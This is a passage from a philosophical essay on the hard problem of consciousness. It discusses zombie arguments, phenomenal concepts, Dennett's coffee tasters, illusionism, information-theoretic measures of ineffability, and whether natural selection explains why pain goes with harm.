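Something is conceivable in this sense if reasoning alone cannot rule it out. It is metaphysically possible if the world could have been that way, perhaps with different laws of nature. The third premise is widely accepted. In an image Chalmers takes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, if zombies are possible, then God, having made every particle, would have had more work to do to make anyone conscious. For the region account, the possibility of zombies would mean that being in a region is not the same thing as having a quale, because a zombie would be in the region without having the quale.

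Some philosophers reject the first premise. Robert Van Gulick argues that once we have a good explanation of consciousness, we will no longer find zombies conceivable, so relying on them now begs the question. Chalmers replies that future science will bring only more structure and dynamics, from which nobody will be able to deduce experience. This reply uses both premises of his explanatory argument, so someone who rejects either has no reason to accept it.

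The second premise, that whatever is conceivable is possible, seems to have a simple counterexample. It is conceivable that water is not H₂O, since chemists might have found that the stuff in lakes was something else. But Kripke argued that if water is H₂O, it could not have been anything else. If he is right, water not being H₂O is conceivable but impossible.

Kripke explained such cases as misdescriptions. There could have been a world with XYZ in its lakes, and our only mistake is to call that stuff water. He thought this explanation fails for pain. Levine's *Materialism and Qualia* sets out the argument by comparing "pain is the firing of C-fibres" with "heat is the motion of molecules". Something can produce the sensation of heat without being heat, but anything that feels exactly like pain is pain. So if we can conceive of pain without C-fibres firing, we can't be misdescribing something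 else that only feels like pain.

Chalmers turns this into a general rule. If reasoning cannot rule out a description, there is a possible world that would make the description true if it turned out to be the actual world. The XYZ world does this for "water is not H₂O". By the same rule, some possible world does it for "all the physical facts are as they are, but nobody is conscious". Chalmers allows one way to resist this argument, since this world might copy the structure of our physics but differ in whatever underlies it.

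Levine rejects the rule because nothing guarantees that our ideas, however clear, match what is really possible. Chalmers answers that if brain states and experiences had a necessary connection that nobody could deduce, even from a complete physical description, it would be unlike any other necessity that we know of. He adds that philosophers believe in such a connection mainly to save physicalism. Levine does give an independent reason for physicalism: if the pain of a burn is not physical, it is hard to see how it could make anyone pull their hand away. That is a reason to think that the connection exists, but it does not explain why this connection, unlike others, should be impossible to deduce.

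### One region, two concepts

Many physicalists now try to explain this gap by appealing to how people think about their own experiences. They hold that a quale is identical to a certain physical or functional state, and that we have two kinds of concept for it. We can think of the red region as the one with certain coordinates, causes and effects, or through a phenomenal concept, which we apply to an experience by having it and attending to it. On this view, the gap lies between our concepts, not between two things in the world.

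Supporters disagree about how phenomenal concepts work. For Brian Loar, they resemble the concept of someone who can recognise a kind of cactus as "one of those" without knowing anything about botany. Others, including John Perry, compare them with "now". Someone could know the time of every event in history and still not know what time it is now. David Papineau compares phenomenal concepts to quotation marks, with the experience itself filling the space between them. Balog defends a view of this last type, which applies to the region account as follows:

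1. Being in the red region is the same thing as having a red quale.
2. When a person thinks "this is what red is like" while seeing red, the thought contains that state, as a quotation contains the words it quotes.
3. The thought refers to the state because it contains it, not because it describes it, so it carries no information about coordinates or neurons.
4. Nobody can therefore deduce the thought from a description of the region. This is why Mary learns something, why zombies are conceivable, and why it always seems sensible to ask why the region feels like anything.
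5. All of this could happen in a purely physical brain, so the gap is not evidence that the quale is something more than the region.

Philosophers dispute several of these steps. In *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery*, Ball denies that any concept requires having had a particular experience, so Mary could already have the ordinary concept of seeing red inside her room. Another objection starts from the fact that the Morning Star and the Evening Star are both Venus. People could think of them as two things because Venus has two properties, appearing in one place at dawn and in another at dusk. If people likewise think of one brain state in two ways, it seems to need two properties, one of which might be a non-physical feel. Levine replies that the two properties can be harmless, such as being what I am now experiencing and being what normally causes certain behaviour.

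Chalmers's objection to the identity claim itself is more serious. Biologists can deduce from a full physical description that genes are made of DNA, because the description shows that DNA does what genes do. Nobody can deduce in this way that a quale is a region. Elsewhere in science, principles that we cannot deduce from anything deeper are basic laws, and laws connect different things, which suggests that a quale and its region are different things too. Papineau answers that identities never need explaining. We can ask for evidence that Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens, for example, but it makes no sense to ask why he is. However, we can see how the evidence settles that case, whereas the evidence that a quale accompanies a region would be the same whether the two were identical or connected by a law.

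### Chalmers's master argument

In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) argues that no theory of phenomenal concepts can explain the explanatory gap in physical terms. Each theory relies on people having some special feature, such as thoughts that contain the experiences they are about. Chalmers asks whether a physical duplicate of a person could conceivably lack that feature.

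1. If a duplicate could conceivably lack the feature, physical facts do not explain C.
2. If a duplicate could not conceivably lack it, C does not explain what we know about our own experience.
3. Therefore, either physical facts do not explain C, or C does not explain what we know about our own experience.

The first premise applies the test Levine uses for boiling water. If we can conceive of all the physical facts holding without the feature, those facts don't fully explain it, and there is a new gap between the brain and its phenomenal concepts.

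To support the second, Chalmers imagines Mary's zombie twin leaving a black-and-white room. Zombie Mary can now sort red things from green ones and think "I am in this state now". If every duplicate has the special feature, she has it too. But she does not seem to learn what red is like, because for her it is not like anything. Mary does learn this, so her knowledge cannot come from the feature. In terms of the region account, a brain state can contain another brain state as a quotation contains words, but this gives the person knowledge of a feeling only if the inner state is felt.

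Some physicalists reply that Zombie Mary learns just as much as Mary, but about a different state, which Chalmers calls "schmenomenal". Her beliefs about it would be as true and well supported as Mary's beliefs about red. Chalmers thinks that a creature with an equally rich inner life of a different kind may be conceivable, but that it would not be a zombie, because we imagine zombies as having a much poorer inner life than ours.

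Balog accepts both parts of Chalmers's conclusion but denies that they threaten physicalism. She points out that we can describe the special feature in two vocabularies.

| How we describe the feature | Do physical facts explain it? | Does it explain what Mary learns? |
|---|---|---|
| In physical terms, as one brain state containing another | Yes | No |
| In phenomenal terms, as a thought containing an experience | No | Yes |

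A physicalist would say that both rows describe the same fact. On this view, the gap between them is the same explanatory gap as before, and a theory of phenomenal concepts predicts that it will appear wherever we describe something in phenomenal terms. Chalmers objects that this explanation is circular, because it uses phenomenal concepts to explain away a gap in the explanation of those same concepts. Balog answers that Chalmers also assumes what he needs to prove, which is that a gap in explanation shows a gap in nature.

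She calls the result a stalemate and suggests comparing the two positions by their simplicity and by how well they explain other things, such as how the mind affects the body. Carruthers and Veillet, in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, also defend the reply against Chalmers.

The region account can survive a stalemate as a claim about what qualia are, but a stalemate gives readers no reason to believe that claim. A defender who argues this way also accepts that nobody will ever be able to deduce from facts about regions that being in one feels like anything, as we can deduce from facts about water's molecules that it boils. The defender instead explains why we cannot do this, which is less than many people want from a theory of consciousness.

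### What the structure is a structure of

Chalmers's rule about possible worlds does not rule out Russellian monism, which some philosophers prefer to both physicalism and ordinary dualism. In *The Analysis of Matter*, Bertrand Russell observed that physics describes how things relate to one another and to us, but not what they are like in themselves. For example, we know that mass resists acceleration, but not what has this tendency. The felt qualities of our experiences seem to be intrinsic properties, and they may be the only ones we know directly. Russellian monism combines these ideas by proposing that the intrinsic properties underlying physical structure are experiences, or "protophenomenal" properties that together make up experiences.

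A Russellian can accept the first three steps of the region account. On this view, the positions and distances in colour space explain how colours relate to one another, and experience is what occupies the positions. Mary's books described only relations, so they did not tell her what red is like. The zombie world we imagine shares the structure of ours but not its intrinsic nature. Experience also helps cause behaviour, because it underlies all physical causes, and physicists do not have to change any laws.

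The main difficulty is the combination problem, which goes back to William James. If each particle in a brain has a tiny experience or something like one, it is unclear how billions of them add up to one person seeing one tomato against green leaves. Chalmers considers this easily the most serious problem for the view, and thinks it is an open question whether it can be solved.

The particles in V4 are of the same kinds whether a person sees red or green, and of the same kinds as the particles in the person's kidneys. The difference between seeing red and seeing green must therefore come from how the particles are arranged. A Russellian then has to explain how one arrangement produces red and another produces green, and nobody has a detailed theory of this. A Russellian could instead say that whole patterns of neural activity have their own intrinsic qualities, which the particles do not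 supply. But if the particles already cause everything that happens, those extra qualities would have no effects.

It is also unclear whether we need the view, since philosophers disagree about whether every tendency must have something intrinsic underneath it. Daniel Stoljar distinguishes several versions of the argument from structure and dynamics and argues that none succeeds. If he is right, a defender of the region account does not have to look for experience beneath the structure.

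### Quality spaces as a path to the hard problem

Song (2025), in *Understanding the qualitative nature of human consciousness*, describes the hard problem as understanding what conscious experiences feel like from a first-person perspective. The letter supports Fleming and Shea's proposal to study quality spaces experimentally by comparing how similar experiences seem with how similar the brain's activity patterns are. This addresses the which-question, about which experience someone has. Chalmers's version of the hard problem also includes the whether-question, about whether there is any experience at all, which this comparison does not address.

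Song raises two challenges for the approach: how to infer what an experience is like from judgements of similarity, and how to connect what it is like to the nature of neural activity. Mary faced the first problem with her coordinates, because she could not work out from the similarities between colours how any of them looked. Experimenters who have seen colours can avoid this problem in practice. If they learn that someone's state lies between those for red and yellow, they can imagine orange. But if they learn that a bat's state during echolocation lies between two others, they have no familiar experience to start from.

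Suppose the approach succeeds completely, so that researchers find a brain area where the distances between activity patterns match people's judgements of all 93 colours, and they can tell from a scan which colour someone is seeing. They would then know a great deal about which experience goes with which state. But every state in this study would come from someone who saw the colour and judged it, so the study could not show what distinguishes felt states from unfelt ones. Adding masked colours that people say they did not see might reveal that difference. Even then, the scans could not settle whether the quale is the region, as a physicalist would say, or a law connects the two, as Chalmers would say, because both would expect the same match.

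## Whether experience only seems to need a further explanation

Defenders of phenomenal concepts accept that qualia are real and try to explain why nobody can deduce them from a physical description. Other physicalists think this concedes too much. They hold that explaining what people can tell apart, remember, want and say would explain everything, including why people are convinced that something has been left out.

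### Two coffee tasters

In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett lists four properties that philosophers have traditionally given to qualia. On this view, qualia are ineffable, because nobody can say exactly how something looks or tastes to them. They are intrinsic, meaning that what they are doesn't depend on their relations to anything else. They are private, because no outside test can compare one person's with another's. The person who has them also knows them directly. Dennett grants that experiences are real and have properties, but denies that any of these properties are special in the ways philosophers have supposed.

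He argues for this with a story about two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, whose job is to keep the taste of Maxwell House coffee the same from year to year. Both loved the coffee at first but no longer like it. Chase says the coffee tastes as it always did, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says his standards are the same, but something has gone wrong with his taste buds or another part of his perceptual system, so the coffee tastes different.

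Either man could be wrong about himself. Suppose a taster's liking for a coffee equals how mellow it tastes to him minus how mellow he wants it to be.

| | Mellowness he tastes | Mellowness he wants | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years ago | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Now, if only his standards changed | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Now, if only the taste changed | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Now, if both changed | 6 | 7 | −1 |

Dennett agrees that tests could help with the extreme cases. If Chase cannot recognise a coffee he drank a few minutes ago, we should doubt his claim that a taste has stayed the same for six years. But behaviour reflects both the taste and the taster's standard for judging it, so no test of behaviour can tell a small change in one from a small change in the other. The tasters' memories cannot do this either. Adults are often surprised by how small their old classroom desks are, perhaps because their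 standard for "large" grew with them and their memories did not adjust.

Looking inside the brain may not help either. Suppose surgeons rewire Chase's taste buds so that sugar tastes salty, and he adapts completely, like the person who took Palmer's invertacillin. Physiologists then find that his brain adapted by changing how it compares present tastes with remembered ones. They could know every detail of this process and still not know whether the quale arises before or after the comparison, and Chase can't tell them.

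Chase's wife suggests instead that disliking the coffee changes how it tastes. On this view Chase can be sure that the taste has changed, because his reaction is part of it. But if the taste depends on his reaction, it is not intrinsic. Dennett concludes that nobody has a settled idea of whether "that taste" includes the reactions, and that it would be better to stop talking about qualia.

Dennett's story of the coffee tasters Chase and Sanborn is good evidence against the combination of properties traditionally attributed to qualia, but it depends on comparisons over time. Someone may be unable to say whether today's toothache feels like last year's, yet have no doubt that it hurts. Dennett replies that there is little point in claiming to know "how it is with me right now" if nothing follows from it about whether one is in Chase's position or Sanborn's. However, the hard problem requires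 only that the coffee tastes some way now.

The region account is compatible with most of Dennett's argument, because it doesn't treat qualia as intrinsic. Its regions are relative to a purpose, so coffee could taste the same to Chase for one purpose but different for another. For example, his state could remain in the region he uses to recognise Maxwell House while leaving the region that makes him want another cup.

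### No second medium

The retina turns light into trains of electrical spikes, and the ear does the same with sound. Dennett (2015), in *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?*, argues that the brain has no later stage that, like a television, turns the spikes back into something like colour and sound, and that such a stage would be useless. To say "that's red" or reach for a tomato, the brain would have to convert the inner colour back into spikes, because spikes control the muscles. The original spikes already carried the information that guides these actions.

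Dennett imagines showing a film to Stone Age hunter-gatherers. They could understand a reel of film, because each frame has small patches of colour on it. A DVD would puzzle them, because it holds only a pattern that a machine can turn into pictures and sounds. He thinks people who insist that there are colours in the mind make the same mistake, except that the brain doesn't need the final conversion into pictures and sounds. To avoid firing on ambulances, a military drone could check its video for red crosses by processing the numbers from its camera, and a screen inside the drone would not help it.

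Dennett also thinks that people first judge that they see a red stripe, and get the idea of an inner red stripe from that judgement. They suppose instead that the inner stripe causes the judgement. In an illusion called colour phi, a red disc flashes and then a green disc flashes a little to one side. People see one disc that turns green as it moves across. The brain had no information about the green disc before the second flash, so it must have worked out the change of colour afterwards. It does not need to represent the events in the order they seem to happen, just as someone who hears "Tom arrived after Bill" hears about Tom first but learns that Bill arrived first.

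The region account also has no second medium, since it does not require anything in V4 to be red for a person to see red. But Chalmers does not need a second medium either. He can agree that spikes produce all our judgments and actions, and still ask why a brain with those spikes has any experience. Dennett's argument removes one reason for thinking that experience involves something extra, but people who feel sure that it does usually have other reasons.

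### Illusionism and the meta-problem

Philosophers now usually call this kind of view illusionism, a name Keith Frankish proposed. Chrisley and Sloman (2016), in *Functionalism, Revisionism, and Qualia*, quote his distinction between strong and weak forms. On the weak form, felt qualities are real physical properties that introspection misrepresents as ineffable, intrinsic and so on. On the strong form, which Frankish holds, phenomenal consciousness itself is an illusion, and the task is to explain why it seems to exist.

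Chrisley and Sloman think "hallucination" would be a better word for Frankish's view. In the usual sense, someone under an illusion sees a real thing that looks different from how it is, such as a straight stick that looks bent in water, while someone who hallucinates a stick has no real stick in view. Step 4 of the region account identifies a quale with being in a region, so it fits the weak form of illusionism, in which the quale is as real as the stick and people are wrong only about what it is like in itself. A defender who keeps the regions but denies that qualia exist holds the strong form.

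Both forms have to explain why people believe what they do about experience. In 2018, Chalmers named the problem of explaining why we think and say that there is a hard problem the "meta-problem of consciousness". He is not an illusionist, but he accepts that the question matters to everyone. When someone says "science will never explain the redness of red", neuroscientists should in principle be able to find out what made their lips and tongue move. The meta-problem is therefore one of the easy problems, in Chalmers's sense.

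Illusionists can argue against realists that if a complete explanation of why people believe in qualia never mentions qualia, people would believe in them whether or not they existed, so the belief is no evidence for them. Chalmers can answer that he observes his own experience and does not infer it from what he says or believes about it. An identity theorist can answer that if qualia are regions in a representation space, an explanation that mentions the regions does mention qualia, just as the full explanation of why people believe in trees mentions trees. People would then be right that qualia exist but wrong that they are simple and could not be physical, and the region account offers a possible explanation for that mistake.

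### Why a region would seem simple

The toy eye reduced responses of 80 and 40, or 20 and 10, to the single value 2. Suppose that the part of the system that controls speech can compare this 2 with other values but has no access to the original responses or the division. The system can then report that the fruit is the same colour in the sun and in the shade, and that this colour is closer to one colour than to another. It cannot report what the colour consists of, because the components were lost at an earlier stage. If it assumed that its access was complete, it would conclude that the colour had no components.

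Dennett gives a similar explanation of why smells and colours seem to have no parts. If our eyes resolved space as poorly as our noses do, he suggests, a passing bird would make the whole sky go "all birdish", and that quality would seem as indescribable as the smell of violets.

The limit can move, as *Quining Qualia* shows with a guitar. When you pluck the lowest string, the note seems to be one indivisible guitar sound. If you then touch the string lightly at its midpoint and pluck it again, you hear a purer note an octave higher. When you pluck the open string again, you can hear the higher note inside the lower one. The higher note was there the first time too, and it helped you recognise the sound as a guitar's. The sound seemed simple because you couldn't yet pick out its parts.

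Dennett adds that people can refer to a quality they cannot describe. Spies have identified each other by matching halves of a torn Jello box. The torn edge is too irregular to describe well enough for someone else to reproduce, but the two halves fit together. The only practical way to specify one edge's shape is to hold up the other half and say "the shape that fits this". Similarly, "how red looks" may mean whatever puts a person's nervous system into a certain state. The state is hard to describe because it carries so much information, not because it lies outside science.

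Dennett's later paper suggests that other people also shape what we can report. A language spoken only on an isolated island can become enormously complicated, but it gets simpler when outsiders need to learn it. He speculates that the way we describe our minds has been simplified in a similar way, leaving us with access mainly to what we can usefully tell others.

### Ineffability in bits

Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, turn these ideas into measurements. They measure how rich a state is by its entropy, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it would take, on average, to find out which state it is:

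H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of state x. Ineffability is the information about X that is still missing when one knows a later state Y, such as what the person says:

H(X|Y) = H(X) − I(X;Y),

where I(X;Y) is the information that X and Y share.

They apply these measures to working memory, the brain's short-term store. At any moment its activity is a point in a representation space, and the point moves as neurons excite and inhibit one another. Some places in the space are attractors, where activity settles and tends to stay, like a marble at the bottom of a bowl. An attractor's basin is the set of starting points from which activity moves to it. Basins do not overlap, so they divide the space into regions. A spoken report depends only on which attractor the activity reaches.

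Suppose, in an invented example, that a person can be in any of 64 equally likely colour states. There are 8 attractors, each with a basin of 8 states, and 4 colour words, each covering 2 attractors.

| Stage | Possible values | Information about the colour state | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 64 | 6 bits | 0 bits |
| Attractor | 8 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Word | 4 | 2 bits | 4 bits |

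A listener who hears the word "red" knows that the speaker was in one of 16 states, and would need four more yes-or-no answers to find out which. Once the activity has settled, the speaker can give only one of these answers, by saying which of the two attractors it reached. The other three bits are lost. So "I can't put it into words" could mean that the speaker lacks a word for the attractor, which a painter might have, or that the speaker has lost the other three bits, which no new vocabulary could recover afterwards.

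Experiments give some support to the idea that brains settle into a few distinct states. Ji and colleagues cite recordings from the part of the mouse cortex that handles sound, in which each small group of neurons had only one to three distinct patterns of response. A program could identify sounds from the combination of these patterns with 86.2% accuracy, against 87.3% when it used the full activity. This is good evidence for distinct states, but it also shows that they need not lose much information, because many groups of neurons, each with only a few possible responses, can together distinguish a large number of sounds. The recordings don't show how much information is lost in human colour vision.

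Ji and colleagues leave open whether experience depends on the whole path that neural activity takes or only on the attractor. If it depends on the path, an experience can contain more than the person could ever report, as some realists believe. Illusionists can use the same model to explain why experience seems richer than it is. The amount of information lost depends on the person's own neural states, so the brain could roughly estimate it, and that estimate could lead the person to say that the experience was more than they could describe.

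For conversations between people, Ji and colleagues prefer Kolmogorov complexity to entropy as a measure. If Bob thinks of Beethoven whenever Alice talks about tennis, little is lost on the entropy measure because his thoughts reliably indicate hers, even though he is not thinking about tennis. Kolmogorov complexity here is the length of the shortest computer program that could reconstruct Alice's state from Bob's. They prove a result linking greater differences between two people's cognitive make-up to greater ineffability, and connect it to Mary in her black-and-white room, whose difficulty might come from a difference between brains rather than a lack of facts.

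### Qualia in a virtual machine

Privacy also needs an explanation, and Chrisley and Sloman start theirs from virtual machines, which are running programs considered apart from the electronics that run them. A web browser, for example, has open tabs and a history, although an engineer who examined the chips would find only voltages. Chrisley and Sloman propose that qualia are properties of the states of a virtual machine running in the brain, specifically of the states that cause people to talk and think about qualia.

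Suppose that such a machine monitors its own states and learns to sort them into categories without being given labels. One of these categories, C, gets its meaning only from the machine's other categories and the history through which it learned them. It makes sense to ask whether another machine has a state that plays the same role that C plays in the first, but not whether the other machine has C itself. Chrisley and Sloman compare the second question to asking whether a place on a moving train is the same as a place beside the track. A cup on the train can stay in the same place on its table while travelling fifty miles.

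On their view, some thoughts about qualia are private and cannot be shared even between exact duplicates, but an outside observer could study the qualia themselves. People then mistake the privacy of the thoughts for a feature of the qualia. Kawakita and colleagues match two groups' colours to try to answer the question that does make sense, which is what state in one group plays the same part as a given state in the other.

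The same reply applies to Palmer's case of two people who tell the same shades apart although one of them sees more vivid colours. In a similar case, which the philosophers Lieven Decock and Igor Douven call qualia compression, all of one person's colour experiences would fit into a small part of the other's colour space. Chrisley and Sloman could say that "more vivid" has no meaning here because the two people have no common scale. Someone who thinks a colour is vivid in itself will find this as unconvincing as the functionalist's answer to Invert.

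Chrisley and Sloman also leave open whether qualia exist. People once had false theories of gold but were still talking about gold, because gold caused their talk. By contrast, nothing unified enough to count as a witch caused people to talk about witches. Scientists will have to find out whether "qualia" is more like "gold" or "witch". If human brains turn out to have no suitable states, engineers might still build robots that do, so robots could have qualia while people had none. Chrisley and Sloman add that such a robot might wrongly insist that, not being biological, it had no qualia.

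### Whether seeming is already an experience

A common objection to illusionism is that it refutes itself. A person who hallucinates a dagger has an experience as of a dagger, so if I hallucinate that I have experiences, I have at least one. Kripke's point that anything that feels exactly like pain is pain illustrates the problem.

Illusionists reply that "seems" does not always describe an experience. "It seems that the shop is shut" reports a judgement, which need not come with any particular feeling. Dennett uses "judgement" both for the drone's detection of a red cross and for the brain's detection of a red stripe. If red paint on a roof happens to form a cross, the drone will wrongly judge that it has found a hospital, without having any experience of one. An illusionist can say that a brain also makes false judgements about its own states, and that "I am having an experience with an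 indescribable quality" is one of them.

This answer is consistent, so illusionism does not refute itself. It is still hard to accept, because someone with a burnt hand does not usually think that they have merely judged themselves to be in pain. Illusionists expect this reaction, since their theory is about why the judgement is so hard to give up. Realists expect it too, so it is only weak evidence for or against illusionism.

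Chrisley and Sloman point out that the weak form avoids the difficulty. It holds that experiences exist and people are wrong only about some of their properties, so there is a conscious subject to be mistaken. The weak form explains why a felt state seems simple and private, but it still has to explain why the state is felt.

### Whether the mechanism is specific enough

Another objection is that limited access to one's own processing might make any state hard to describe, whether or not it is felt. A program that converts a pixel's 24-bit colour into one of English's eleven basic colour words loses more than 20 bits of information if every colour is equally likely. By Ji and colleagues' measure, the pixel's state is highly ineffable to anyone who has only the word, but the program does not puzzle over it.

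Blindsight shows the same gap in people. When G.Y. guesses where a target is, he has access to the answer but not to the processing that produced it. Yet he calls it a guess and doesn't say that the target has an indescribable look. A defender can reply that his hunches carry too little information to seem ineffable. If a hunch only distinguishes a vertical line from a horizontal one, it contains one bit, and the word "vertical" expresses all of it. Colours seem ineffable because each has a place among thousands of others, most of which have no name.

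Richness and limited access don't fully explain why experience seems to need a further explanation. Most people can recognise a friend's voice but can't say how, and a cyclist can't list the adjustments that keep the bicycle upright, yet people don't conclude that physics must leave out voice recognition or balance. Richness and limited access explain why people say "I can't describe it", but solving the meta-problem also requires explaining why they say "no account of the brain could explain it".

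Dennett tries to supply the missing part with a theory of expectation. On this theory, the brain predicts its own reactions as well as the outside world. When we see a baby, we expect to feel an urge to cuddle it, and when the urge comes, cuteness seems to be a property of the baby. Dennett extends this to colour by imagining a Mr Clapgras, who wakes up with his emotional reactions to colours reversed. He still names and sorts colours correctly, but food looks so disgusting that he has to eat blindfolded. He notices that something is wrong, so he must have expected other reactions. Dennett concludes that such expectations are part of how colours look.

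A critic can describe Mr Clapgras the way Chase described himself, and say that the colours look the same to him but he no longer likes them. The example therefore persuades only those who already accept that reactions are part of an experience's quality. The example also leaves unclear why expecting one's own reactions should produce a belief in something non-physical, rather than a belief like the one that babies are cute.

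### People who find the remainder obvious and people who do not

Discussions of consciousness often stall at the same point. One person says that experience obviously exists and needs explaining. The other describes what the brain does and asks what else there is to explain. The first can define the extra thing only by pointing to examples, such as the taste of chocolate, and the second sincerely does not know what the examples are meant to show.

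The disagreement may come down to what counts as the data. If John says that he has a headache, a careful listener starts from the fact that he said so, since he might be lying. Some people apply the same rule to themselves. They think the thing to explain is the fact that they judge and report that they have a headache, and that the judgement could be wrong in some respects, like any other output of a brain. Dennett recommends this approach to the study of consciousness. Others start from the headache itself. They think they observe it more directly than anything else, and that even evidence from a brain scanner reaches them only through experiences such as looking at a screen. Chalmers starts here, and he has estimated from informal surveys that about two-thirds of people side with him.

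People who start from reports and people who start from experience each find the other side unreasonable. The first group sees a long record of mistaken claims that something, such as life, would need a special explanation. The second sees its opponents doubting the one thing a person cannot be wrong about. The choice of starting point also affects what a theory of consciousness should look like. If consciousness is whatever produces certain reports, its boundaries may be vague, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap. If it is a distinct phenomenon that people observe, there is more reason to expect an exact answer about which systems have it.

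Critics object that this division lumps together different views. Many people who think qualia obviously exist mean only sensations, which they expect neuroscience to explain. Identity theorists, for example, start from experience without believing that anything non-physical is involved. Others reply to the debunkers that people explained even the rainbow, which is not an object in the sky, only because they first agreed that there was an appearance to explain.

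Some people who see nothing puzzling about qualia have suggested that they do not have them. They say they have sensations and memories of sensations, but can find nothing else that people might be talking about. A less drastic possibility is that they have the same experiences as everyone else, and lack only whatever makes experiences seem to need a special explanation. Differences in philosophical background could also explain the disagreement. These possibilities are hard to tell apart, because people use the same words for colours and pains whether or not they find qualia puzzling.

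Only some people with normal colour vision conclude that a complete science of the brain would leave red out, and this variation is a problem for any simple solution to the meta-problem. They all have access to the results of colour processing but not to its details, so they should all find red hard to describe, and as far as anyone can tell they do. Limited access cannot by itself explain why they draw different conclusions.

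## Whether natural selection could explain why processing is felt

People who disagree about whether experience needs a further explanation usually agree that it evolved. Pain keeps animals away from things that injure them, so it seems natural to say that animals feel pain because feeling it helped their ancestors survive. How good this explanation is depends on what we want selection to explain. There are three candidates:

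- The layout of the regions. Why does a fruit in the sun produce nearly the same colour state as a fruit in the shade?
- The fit between a feeling and its role. Why does the state that makes an animal pull away from a hot surface hurt, when it might have felt pleasant?
- The existence of feeling. Why does any of these states feel like anything?

Natural selection and learning explain much of the layout of the representation space, because a nervous system that groups things usefully does better than one that doesn't. It is harder to explain why feelings fit the roles they play, and why processing is felt at all.

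### William James on pleasure and pain

In 1874 the biologist T. H. Huxley told an audience in Belfast that animals, including people, are conscious automata. On this theory, which philosophers now call epiphenomenalism, feelings accompany the work of the brain but cause nothing, like the steam whistle on a locomotive. The psychologist William James, in *Are We Automata?* (1879), credited Shadworth Hodgson with the theory's earliest and ablest statement.

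James's best-known argument against it dates from 1890:

1. Things that harm an animal, such as burns, suffocation and starvation, usually feel bad. Things that help it, such as food and rest, usually feel good.
2. If feelings affect behaviour, selection explains this pattern. An animal that enjoyed suffocating would keep its head underwater and live for four or five minutes.
3. If feelings affect nothing, burns might as well be thrilling and breathing agonising, because animals would survive equally well.
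4. Therefore, feelings affect behaviour.

James knew of exceptions, such as drunkenness, which many people enjoy although it harms them. He argued that these exceptions involve experiences that are not vital or not universal. He cited the physiologist Adolf Fick's remark that if all rivers ran with alcohol, people would by now either hate it or have nerves that could tolerate it.

James also observed that consciousness is most intense when someone hesitates, as before a dangerous leap, and fades when an action becomes a habit. He took this as a sign that consciousness helps us decide what to do. But the brain also works differently during hesitation than during habitual action. An epiphenomenalist can say that this difference in processing both settles the decision and produces the stronger feeling.

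### States with the same effects

Suppose two animals touch the same hot rock. In both, the heat causes a brain state that makes the animal pull its paw away, lick it and avoid the rock the next day. The state hurts in one animal but feels like nothing in the other. If the two states have all the same effects, the animals leave the same number of offspring, so selection cannot favour the one that feels pain. The unfeeling animal resembles a philosophical zombie, except that its brain states only need to have the same effects as the other animal's, not be physically identical to them.

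James would probably object that a third animal, in which the same state feels delightful, would come back to the rock for more. This assumes that delight has to make an animal seek whatever causes it. If feelings are separate from brain states, the laws connecting them could have made delight cause withdrawal. Robinson and Corabi raised this objection to James, as Crummett and Cutter (2021) note in *Psychophysical Harmony*. Selection could produce the pattern James noticed only if feelings had effects and those effects suited the feelings.

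Natural selection explains why pain goes with harm. Suppose a law of nature links one brain state to pain, and that state makes animals withdraw. Animals in which burns cause the state will survive better than animals in which eating causes it, so pain will come to accompany burns. But this takes for granted that pain goes with withdrawal. Crummett and Cutter see nothing wrong with this assumption in biology, since it isn't a biologist's job to explain the laws linking brain states to feelings.

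An epiphenomenalist can give the same explanation, because the explanation doesn't require the pain itself to do anything. Saad (2022), in *Harmony in a panpsychist world*, therefore thinks the match between feelings and behaviour is not a special problem for epiphenomenalism. Anyone who posits laws linking brain states to feelings has to explain why those laws produce a match.

Hedda Hassel Mørch offers a way to defend James. She argues that we cannot conceive of pain having just any effects. If pain has any power at all, she says, it disposes a person to try to get rid of it. Crummett and Cutter find this plausible for mental effects, such as trying, but think it fails for physical effects, because we can conceive of a pain that moves particles in the brain in ways that do nothing to help the person avoid it.

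### Kastrup's argument

The philosopher Bernardo Kastrup goes further than James in IAI's *Consciousness Cannot Have Evolved*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If the brain produces experience, experience must have helped animals survive, or selection would not have kept it.
2. According to materialism, things have effects only through their quantities, such as mass and charge.
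3. Experiences are qualities, which quantities cannot fully describe.
4. So if materialism is true, experiences have no effects, and selection could not have kept them.

Kastrup concludes that consciousness did not evolve. One weakness in his argument is that organisms have many features that did not help them survive. In 1982, when Frank Jackson still defended epiphenomenalism, he gave the example of the polar bear's coat. Its weight is a disadvantage, but selection favoured warm coats, and warm coats are heavy. Experience might likewise be a by-product of useful processing.

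A functionalist rejects the third step. In the earlier example, the colour state for ripe fruit was a pair of numbers, (0.33, −0.39), and whether the animal reaches for the fruit depends on those numbers. If being in that region is the experience, then the experience has effects through its quantities, just as heat does through the motion of molecules. Kastrup supports the step by pointing out that telling someone the frequency of red light does not tell them what red looks like. Mary's story illustrates the same point, and physicalists have replied to it without mentioning evolution. Someone who rejects those replies already has a reason to reject materialism, so the premise about selection adds little.

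An evolutionary explanation of the fit between feeling and function therefore faces a dilemma. If the feeling is the functional state, selection for the state is also selection for the feeling. A state that makes an animal withdraw, protect the injury and want relief is then pain, and the fit needs no further explanation. If the feeling is something more, selection explains why animals have the state but not why it comes with this feeling instead of another. Step 4 of the region account commits its defenders to the first option.

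### A world where burns feel delightful

People who take the second option need some other explanation of the fit. Crummett and Cutter use the term "psychophysical harmony" for the fortunate ways in which feelings match brain states, behaviour and one another. They first assume that feelings are not physical and that physical causes can explain everything the body does, then ask what would happen if the laws of nature swapped pain with pleasure.

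| | Brain state | What the person does | Feeling in our world | Feeling in the swapped world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touches a hot pan | X | Pulls away, says "that hurts", takes care afterwards | Pain | Pleasure |
| Eats when hungry | Y | Keeps eating, says "delicious", comes back for more | Pleasure | Pain |

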